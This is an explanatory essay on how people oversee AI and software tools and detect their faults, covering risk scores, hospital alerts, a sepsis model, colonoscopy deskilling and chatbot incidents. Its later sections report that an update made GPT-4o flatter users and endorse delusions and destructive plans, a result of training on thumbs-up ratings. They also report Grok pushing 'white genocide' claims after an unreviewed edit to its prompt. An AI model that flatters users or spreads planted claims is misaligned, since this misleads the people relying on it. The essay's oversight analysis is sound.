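In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat the search for inaccurate or unfair outputs as a *signal detection* problem, as do Gaube and colleagues. Signal detection theory separates two things that affect every override: how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and how suspicious the person has to be before acting.

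Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Staff override 70% of the wrong ones (their *hit rate*) and 10% of the right ones (their *false-alarm rate*), so they correct 14 errors and change 98 right outputs. Although staff are seven times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, only one override in eight is justified, because right outputs far outnumber wrong ones.

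Overriding this way is better than never overriding only if missing an error does more than seven times as much harm as spoiling a good output. That may well be true of a score that is too low at a child-welfare hotline, but it probably isn't true of a shop's stock orders.

Staff could also demand stronger evidence before they act. The table shows what would happen if they did so but got no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. It uses the standard version of the theory, in which people's levels of suspicion form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong outputs.

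| Share of right outputs that staff override | Errors corrected, out of 20 | Good outputs changed, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 98 |
| 2% | 8 | 20 |
| 1% | 6 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the last row, where staff hardly ever override the tool, is close to the best they can do. Before they look at an output, the odds are 49 to 1 that it is right, so a vague doubt isn't enough to justify an override.

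If a fault made 200 of the 1,000 outputs wrong, staff with the original habits would correct 140 errors and change 80 good outputs. At those rates, overrides correct more outputs than they spoil once more than one output in eight is wrong. A central technical team can often work out that share, which a frontline operator can seldom do from her own cases. Telling staff about a suspected fault, and which outputs it may affect, can therefore improve their overrides long before the repair is ready.

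### Overrides that did harm

De-Arteaga and colleagues could separately examine scores they knew were wrong. Most field studies measure the combined effect of all overrides, including overrides of correct outputs, and several older studies found that effect harmful.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to an earlier version of the paper, the test reached the firms' 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that did not yet. New hires stayed about 15% longer in their jobs with testing, according to ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation, but those who appeared to do so ended up with worse hires on average than managers with similar applicants.

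The evidence for the test's effect is fairly convincing because the firms introduced it in stages. The comparison between managers is weaker evidence, since those who often overrode the test may have differed in other ways. Still, if managers had mostly overridden the test to correct its errors, their hires should have been better.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested discretion more directly in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, which measured how profits changed when merchants at a car spare parts retailer could override a data-driven tool. They concluded that companies should reconsider how much power managers have to override such tools. Fogliato and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, add that the effect can differ between groups of decisions. They also cite research on store managers who improved on automatic stock orders by considering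 in-store handling costs, which the software left out.

Overrides seem to help when staff have relevant information that the tool lacks. The store managers knew about handling costs, and the hotline screeners had the complete records and the caller's account. But hiring managers also had extra information, from interviews and CVs, and it apparently misled them more often than it helped. An organisation therefore has to check what happened after its staff's overrides to find out whether their extra information is useful.

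### A trial with and without the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar risk score in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could look at a score based on the family's past welfare records. Using it was optional, but they consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

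The trial covered 4,681 children. Those in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams with the score became better at choosing which children to investigate, and investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries more often. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or investigate high-scoring children more often.

The clearest evidence on overrides comes from children with the highest score, 20, whom the teams decided not to investigate. When the teams could not see the score, the children they did not investigate later suffered more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations on an index of hospital visits. When they could see it, the difference from average was only about 0.1 standard deviations. The groups were small and the improvement is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07), but it suggests that the teams'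 disagreements with the tool became more accurate once they could see the score.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this rule did no better than the teams that had the score. It would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. Grimon and Mills saw little to gain from forcing the teams to follow high scores more often.

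Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those in which the teams noted uncertainty. When teams had the score, they wrote more often about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what was new.

The staff worked under better conditions than many frontline operators do. Several people discussed each case, they had information that the tool lacked, and the score was a prediction rather than an instruction. The trial is good evidence that people can improve on an ordinary imperfect prediction. But the tool was working as intended, so the trial did not test whether a team would notice missing data.

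### Training and explanations

Before the launch, the hotline's screeners had one three-hour training session, mainly on what risk models are, how the county's model worked and how well it predicted. The tool showed them a score without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that showing screeners the model's inputs might have exposed the glitch, since a screener could have seen a zero beside a family with a long history. They also saw a risk that screeners would trust the displayed inputs and stop opening the original records.

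Earlier experiments support both possibilities. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite one in which explanations helped people understand how Facebook's News Feed worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can make people rely too much on a tool. They describe mixed results for another remedy, asking people for their own judgement before showing them the tool's.

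Gaube and colleagues point to more basic obstacles, including badly designed screens, too little time to look, and lapses of attention or motivation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warns that adding a person to an automated decision is unlikely to prevent harm by itself, often because the person has too little control over the system. Teaching screeners to recognise a suspicious zero would help little if their screens didn't show the inputs.

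Training can also appear to work when it has only made people more suspicious. Suppose the staff in the example take a course and then catch 85% of wrong outputs instead of 70%. If they also override 22% of the right ones, they are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. They correct 17 errors instead of 14, but they change about 216 good outputs instead of 98. To find out whether training has improved its staff's judgement or only made them more suspicious, an organisation has to test them on right outputs as well as wrong ones.

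## Hospitals: clinicians who override alerts and the teams that repair them

The hotline's screeners corrected many wrong scores one report at a time, but the fault behind them lasted two and a half years. Hospitals have a similar problem with *clinical decision support*, software that shows doctors and nurses alerts and reminders as they work in a patient's electronic record. Much of it follows simple rules, such as showing a reminder to order a blood test once a year, but some newer alerts come from AI models that estimate a patient's risk.

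A clinician can usually dismiss an alert for one patient, but only the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, which manages its clinical software, can change the rule or switch it off. The people who govern alerts are often clinicians themselves. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, researchers interviewed two pharmacists and two nurses from the groups that govern alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

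### Four faults at one hospital

Brigham and Women's had built its own record system for outpatients, so its researchers could read the source code and question the developers. Wright, Hickman and colleagues used this access to reconstruct four faults in its alerts in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016). The alerts followed written rules, but an AI model that reads the same drug codes and test results could fail for similar reasons.

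Wright discovered the first fault by accident in February 2013, while demonstrating a reminder about amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. The reminder should have appeared for anyone who had taken the drug for a year without a recent thyroid test, but for several test patients it didn't. The drug's internal code had changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, and the rule still checked for 40.

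Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients were not due a reminder for a year. The number of reminders therefore fell slowly, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started. The hospital corrected the rule the day after the demonstration, more than three years after the code changed.

The researchers then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared. The graphs showed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Staff had recorded no change to the rule since 2006, and the automatic change log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes. They found that someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by mistake, and left the values blank. The software treated the blank conditions as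 false, so the reminder stopped appearing. Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording it, and the researchers learned of the fault only after it had ended.

The other two faults produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, reminders appeared for patients they did not fit, often several times. A healthy two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test. In the last case, a separate service that sorted drugs into classes malfunctioned after a server restarted. It returned no drugs for the antiplatelet class, which includes aspirin, so the system recommended antiplatelet drugs for heart patients who were already taking them.

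Wright and colleagues estimated how many alerts should have appeared from the days when each alert worked, allowing for weekends and long-term growth.

| Fault | Alerts that appeared | Who noticed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code for amiodarone | 23,519 instead of 33,293 | A researcher, by chance | More than 3 years |
| Mistaken edit to the lead-test rule | About 177,000 too few | Researchers, afterwards | 850 days |
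| Software upgrade | 1,240,017 instead of 380,835 | Many users, immediately | A few days |
| Failure of the drug classification service | 94,343 instead of 24,751 | Users, almost immediately | 19 days |

The same alert can appear many times for one patient, so the number of patients involved was probably much smaller.

Users noticed the surplus alerts but not the missing ones. A mammogram reminder for a baby boy is obviously wrong, but a doctor who sees no reminder has no reason to think one is due. The amiodarone fault was easy to repair once someone knew about it. Users reported the antiplatelet fault almost immediately, but the technical teams needed weeks to trace the cause to another system.

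During those 19 days, doctors had to dismiss about 3,700 unnecessary antiplatelet alerts a day. The hospital could in principle have switched the alert off, but that would also have removed about 1,300 appropriate reminders a day.

### How common such faults are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for a health organisation's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Software upgrades and changed codes were the most common causes, each named by 18 officers. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only six had found any by reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users.

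The sample was small, and officers who had had trouble with alerts may have been more likely to reply. But they could report only the faults they knew about, and a hospital that relies on its users to find faults will miss many of the silent ones. A follow-up by Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems.

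Most hospitals would find it harder to investigate a fault than Brigham and Women's did. The researchers looked up the employers of 50 recent contributors to the officers' mailing list and found that 49 used commercial record systems. Staff at those 49 may be unable to read the source code, so they would probably need the vendor's help to find the cause.

### How overrides hide a fault

Wright and colleagues were surprised that users often knew about malfunctions when the hospital's software developers and patient-safety leaders mostly did not. A busy clinician can solve their own problem in seconds by dismissing a wrong alert, and has little reason to report it because reporting takes longer and mainly helps other people.

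An informatics team can look for faults in the log of overrides, but the log is less useful when clinicians already dismiss most alerts. Suppose they normally dismiss 90 out of 100, and a fault adds 50 false alerts, all of which they dismiss. The override rate rises only from 90% to 93%. If they normally dismissed 20, the same fault would raise the rate from 20% to 47%. The number of alerts rises by half in both cases, so a team that also tracks volume is more likely to notice the fault. When a fault stops alerts from appearing, there is nothing to override, and only a fall in volume can reveal it.

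Frequent irrelevant alerts also lead to *alert fatigue*. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines this as a mental state in which alerts take so much time and energy that clinicians may ignore relevant ones too. One clinician interviewed at Brigham and Women's said of the hospital's sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it". Another would tolerate false alarms about more serious dangers.

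Alert malfunctions and alert fatigue can reinforce each other. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* identifies malfunctions as a cause of overrides, and a clinician who is used to dismissing an alert is less likely to notice when it changes. The informatics team can make alerts more relevant, whereas telling clinicians to pay more attention cannot. For example, the team can make dose warnings depend on the patient's age, kidney problems and other medicines, as *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* recommends.

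### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported a problem with an alert, and the hospital switched it off. The alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI model from Epic, a large electronic records vendor. The model estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, within the next six hours. Michigan's alert threshold was a score of 6 out of 100.

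After the first COVID-19 patients arrived, the nurses reported more sepsis alerts than they could handle. The hospital paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the second paper, chaired the committee.

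Finlayson and colleagues blame *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data that developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many patients now had fevers from COVID-19.

Wong and colleagues were more cautious about whether the alerts were wrong. They counted a week of alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and again three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

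The cancellations removed many healthier patients, but they cannot explain the whole change. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen only from 9% to 14%, but it reached 21%. The remaining patients were probably sicker, the model was producing more false alerts, or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell from their counts how much of the increase was due to a fault in the model.

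The committee had good reason to pause the alerts either way. Accurate alerts are of little use when nurses have no time to respond to them. Singh told Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. Many hospitals had also designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, so it suited COVID-19 patients less well.

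Michigan responded faster than "three to four weeks" suggests, because that period starts with the first COVID-19 patient, before the alerts had increased. Across the 24 hospitals, alerts were still at their usual level in the second week, increased in the third, and rose most steeply in the fourth, when Michigan paused its alerts. The committee could instead have raised the threshold, keeping alerts for the patients with the highest scores. Unlike a pause, choosing a new threshold would have required evidence about COVID-19 patients that hardly anyone had yet.

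Researchers later found that the model was no better than chance when they used only data collected before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model may have been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. If so, patients probably lost little early warning from the pause, though the committee could not have known this in April 2020.

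A doctor would have struggled to notice this weakness at the bedside. If she orders a test because she suspects sepsis and the score then rises, the rise seems to confirm her suspicion. Only an analysis of many patients that tracked when each piece of information entered the record could show that the score was following her decisions.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend dividing the work between clinicians and committees. Clinicians should report patients unlike those they usually see, new ways of recording information, and predictions that have stopped making sense. The committee should monitor accuracy, watch for software changes that affect a model's inputs, and arrange any recalibration or retraining with the developer. It should also acknowledge clinicians' concerns and tell them what it has done in response. Nurses who never hear back may reasonably decide to dismiss alerts instead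 of reporting problems.

### Detecting polyps without AI

Switching off a tool is safer if staff can still do the work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested whether staff could do so at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. After introducing the AI in late 2021, the centres used it only on some days.

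The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

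The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They found no significant change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a modest decline.

The study was not randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and differences between patients as possible explanations for the result. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

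A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's difference between the periods before and after AI was significant once the researchers had adjusted for other factors.

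The less experienced doctors had more time to improve through ordinary practice, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small loss of skill. It also differed from the Polish study because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

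If they are right, the greatest risk comes just after a hospital suspends a tool, because staff who were using it until then are in much the same position as the Polish doctors. The hospital could book fewer patients for the first few days or ask a second doctor to watch the screen.

### Why a reliable tool leaves people unprepared

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer does the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a computer may no longer be good at the work. Yet the operator needs more skill than average, because a takeover is likely to be unusually difficult. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may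 need the most spending on operator training.

The more reliable a tool is, the less practice doctors get at working without it. If a tool is unavailable on one working day in 20, a doctor who works 200 days a year works without it on ten of them. If it is unavailable on one day in 1,000, she gets one such day every five years. The more reliable tool may still be safer, since each day without it would have to cause 50 times as much harm to cancel out the benefit of fewer outages. But as her skills fade, she can also become worse at noticing the tool's mistakes when it is running.

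Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor a reliable machine for long. Studies of attention had shown that even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display where little happened for only about half an hour. Designers therefore had to add automatic alarms, but then someone had to notice if the alarms stopped working. She recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously". The lead-test reminder at Brigham and Women's did the opposite, disappearing for more than two years while similar reminders for other ages continued.

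Her remedies included letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift or practise on a simulator. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of the letters about the Polish study, also recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. They see the change as a reallocation of skill, in which doctors practise one part of the job less and attend more to others. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if a hospital doesn't preserve the skills staff need when the AI is absent or wrong.

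The Polish results raise a doubt about this remedy. After the AI was introduced, the doctors in the study still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, far more practice than a hospital would normally schedule, yet their detection rate apparently fell. Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors may instead have learned to wait for the AI's markings. The letters and the reply cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI help. If this habit is the problem, switching off the AI might not be enough, and training would have to teach doctors to search the whole image.

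Practising without AI on real patients can also harm them if the AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, switching it off for one patient in ten would mean missing adenomas in about eight more patients per thousand. The true number could be lower, because doctors in the trials' comparison groups may have become worse at working without AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. Recorded examinations and simulators avoid this risk, although Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

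### Reporting and monitoring since 2025

Recent American initiatives encourage hospitals to look for faults in AI tools but let the hospitals decide much of how to do it. On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops standards for medical AI, published joint guidance. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists its seven elements, which include continuous quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events. The guidance is not binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

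*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarises the guidance's recommendations for hospitals. Hospitals should add AI incidents to their existing safety-reporting systems and send confidential reports, without identifying details, to independent organisations. Using the existing systems saves nurses from learning another form. Sharing reports could help hospitals discover that they share a fault in the same vendor's product.

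If only events that harmed or nearly harmed a patient count as incidents, staff will not report alerts that they recognised as wrong and dismissed.

In 2026 CHAI followed the guidance with detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The certification covers a hospital's governance, monitoring and training, but not the individual AI products it uses. A certified hospital may therefore still have a faulty tool, though it should be better prepared to find the fault.

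From 30 September to 1 December 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consulted on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in everyday use. It asked for practical experience with monitoring tools, data sources and the interaction between people and AI, and asked what should trigger a reassessment. Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices* (2025) notes that the agency did not intend the request as new guidance. Complaints from nurses triggered the review at Michigan. An upper limit on the number of alerts could have triggered it without them, but would not have caught the missing reminders at Brigham and Women's.

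### What a small hospital can do

CHAI's chief executive said its 2025 guidance should work for hospitals of any size (HIT Consultant, 2025), and community health centres and regional hospitals helped write the playbooks (24x7, *CHAI Releases Governance Playbooks*). But a small hospital may still lack the staff to monitor its software.

A small hospital also has less data. If a hospital with 25 patients had experienced the same changes as the 24 hospitals in the sepsis study, its alerts would have risen from just over two a day to just over three. Even at the old rate, it would have had four or more alerts on about one day in five by chance, so its staff could not have learned much from a single busy day. They would have needed several weeks of data or a comparison with other hospitals' figures.

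Testing known cases requires fewer patients and little technical skill. Wright and colleagues recommend testing both existing and new alerts after every major upgrade, in the system that clinicians actually use. A pharmacist could keep a few fictitious patient records, such as one for a patient who has taken amiodarone for more than a year without a thyroid test. If the reminder doesn't appear, the pharmacist knows something is wrong without reading the rule. Repeating the test every month would also catch changes between upgrades. At Brigham and Women's, monthly tests could have revealed the amiodarone fault about two years earlier.

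A small hospital can also plot how many times each important alert fires per day, since the lead-test fault was obvious on a graph. It should decide in advance which clinician may suspend a tool at night or on a weekend, and make sure its contract allows this without the vendor's consent, as ESMA advises trading firms to do. The vendor will usually have to find the cause of a fault, so the contract should also require it to tell the hospital about changes to codes and software, and about faults other customers have reported.

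## Consumer chatbots: faults that only the developer can repair

A faulty update to ChatGPT, Claude or Grok can reach every user within a day or two. Unlike a hospital dealing with its software vendor, these users usually can't negotiate changes or repairs.

A user who gets a bad answer can ignore it, ask again or give it a thumbs-down. She can also write custom instructions for how the chatbot should behave towards her. For now, these steps affect only her own conversations, and other users get the same model. Her ratings may influence a later round of training.

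A user may also fail to recognise a fault. If a chatbot starts praising everyone's business plans, each user sees only the praise for her own and may well believe it.

### What a business can change for itself

A business that builds a product on someone else's model has more options because it can edit the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. If a shop's assistant starts promising refunds too freely, an employee with access to the prompt can add a line against it within minutes.

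The business can also *pin* a version, which means always requesting the same release of the model. Anthropic doesn't change the configuration or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) behind an existing model name, and it releases updates under new names. OpenAI also offers the name "chat-latest", which, according to its *Changelog*, points to the latest model in ChatGPT for paying users. OpenAI updated it on 24 November 2026 and recommends its GPT-6.2 models for finished products instead. A business that used "chat-latest" would probably receive a faulty ChatGPT update when ChatGPT's own users did.

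Pinning a model version only postpones the change. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and requests to that model fail once it is retired. A business has to switch models by then, and it can switch earlier to escape a fault. Either way, it should test the replacement first, because instructions that suit one model may work badly with another.

### OpenAI's flattering update

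On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to VentureBeat (2025), the new version praised almost any idea, and users reported that it supported even delusions and destructive plans.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for the model's sycophancy, or tendency to flatter and agree. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the fault had got through testing.

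OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several *reward signals* and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can report bad answers through these ratings, but the ratings can also favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

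Before the release, some of the experts who try out each new model by hand said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either. The automated test results were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released it based on that user trial and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

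The trial was weak evidence against the testers' concerns, because people might like a version because it flattered them. Waiting would also have done little harm, since nobody urgently needed ChatGPT to have a new personality. By the rule from the refund example, even a modest suspicion therefore justified a delay. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns like these, even when the trial results look good.

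The table shows how long each step took. OpenAI gave only days for most of them, so the times are approximate.

| Step | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Releasing the update to everyone, Thursday to Friday | 24 hours |
| Monitoring usage and feedback before acting | 48 hours |
| Changing the system prompt, late on Sunday night | Less than 24 hours after the problem became clear |
| Rolling back to the previous version, from Monday | 24 hours |

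The first users to get the update had the flattering version for roughly three and a half days before the prompt changed, and some had it for about five days before the rollback was complete.

OpenAI could edit the prompt quickly because it is only text. The edit reduced much of the harm, but training had made the model prone to flattery, and instructions could only partly offset that. The rollback removed the faulty version. It took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

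OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, so a user who noticed odd answers on the Friday had no easy way to know that the model had changed. OpenAI now says it will announce subtle updates too.

### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

The flattering update affected everyone who used that version of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in August 2025 that spoiled only some of Claude's answers and took much longer to find.

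The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Two more faults appeared in late August. A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. An update also exposed an old fault in a compiler, the software that translates the model's code for the chips it runs on. As a result, the system sometimes discarded the most probable next word. Anthropic's engineers had found a related problem in December 2024 and written a workaround. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler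 fault.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. If a user normally finds five answers in a hundred disappointing, a fault that spoils another 0.8% of answers raises that to about six, and she could easily put the difference down to chance.

The reports also contradicted each other, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some people therefore got one bad answer after another while others got none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. When complaints surged on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

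The company's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a wrong word, and can still pass the test. The results also varied too much between runs to show a small decline clearly.

Anthropic's privacy rules made the investigation harder because they limit when engineers may look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers often could not examine the answers people were complaining about, whereas a hospital can study every scan its AI tool has flagged. A user who reports a bad answer through the app therefore gives the engineers evidence that a complaint on social media usually lacks.

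Pinning a model version would not have protected a business, because the faults were in the software and servers that ran the models. Buying access to Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service would have helped more. At the peak, 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service went to the wrong servers, and on Google's the share stayed below 0.0004%. The other two bugs did not affect either service.

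But a business would have had to know that the fault was Anthropic's. The programmer Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status* on 9 September that the company had announced fixes for two bugs, one of which had lasted almost a month. Before the announcement, a business with a failing product might have spent weeks rewriting its own prompt.

### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. It traced a month of complaints to three changes in its own products, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Businesses that used the models directly through its programming interface were unaffected.

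On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default *effort*, a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users could raise it, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old one after more complaints. Being able to correct a fault evidently isn't enough if users don't know that the setting is the cause, or never look at it.

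On 26 March, Anthropic tried to save time and money by deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour. The deletion was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated it at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Interrupting Claude would not have restored the deleted reasoning. Starting a new session would probably have helped, but users had no way of knowing that. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce.

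The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited the text between the agent's actions to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, a method called *ablation*. One evaluation showed that the line reduced performance by 3%, so they deleted it.

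| Fault | What users could notice | Days until Anthropic corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | Worse answers for some people | 30 |
| Wrong characters, August 2025 | Thai or Chinese text, broken code | 8 |
| Probable words discarded, August 2025 | Uneven quality | 10 for one model, 18 for another |
| Lower default effort, March 2026 | Less capable answers | 34 |
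| Reasoning deleted repeatedly, March 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 |
| Length limits in the prompt, April 2026 | Worse code | 4 |

Anthropic fixed the fault that put wrong characters in answers much sooner than the first routing fault, which mostly made answers vaguely worse. Obvious faults had also been discovered sooner at Brigham and Women's Hospital.

In both years, Anthropic credited users with helping it find the causes, particularly those who sent specific examples its engineers could reproduce. Engineers can learn very little from a complaint like "Claude got worse this week", but a report with the request, the answer and the time can help them separate one fault from another.

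LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for leaving developers without an explanation for seven weeks, during which many assumed they themselves were at fault. Anthropic could not have named the causes in early March, but it could have said sooner that it was looking into the complaints. Developers could then have tried another model or delayed important work.

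### Grok's instructions in May 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok and owns X, the social network where Grok replies to people in public. Other users can see a bad answer there, so it can harm more people than the person who asked.

In February 2025, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could read the prompt, and several spotted the line. xAI removed it, and its co-founder Igor Babuschkin called this evidence that the system was "working as it should", Fortune (2025) reported. But an employee had added the line without asking anyone at the company to confirm it, according to Newsday (2025).

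The next unreviewed change, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, did more damage. Someone altered Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic, and it began to bring up unfounded claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, video games and a television service. Computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true and got an answer about the same subject. Because Grok kept making nearly identical points, she concluded that someone had written the response into its instructions. She had correctly identified the kind of fault, but only xAI could fix it.

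The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI took until late the next day to explain them. Its statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, said the change had circumvented the company's existing review process. xAI promised three things:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
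- It would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### Grok's update in July 2025

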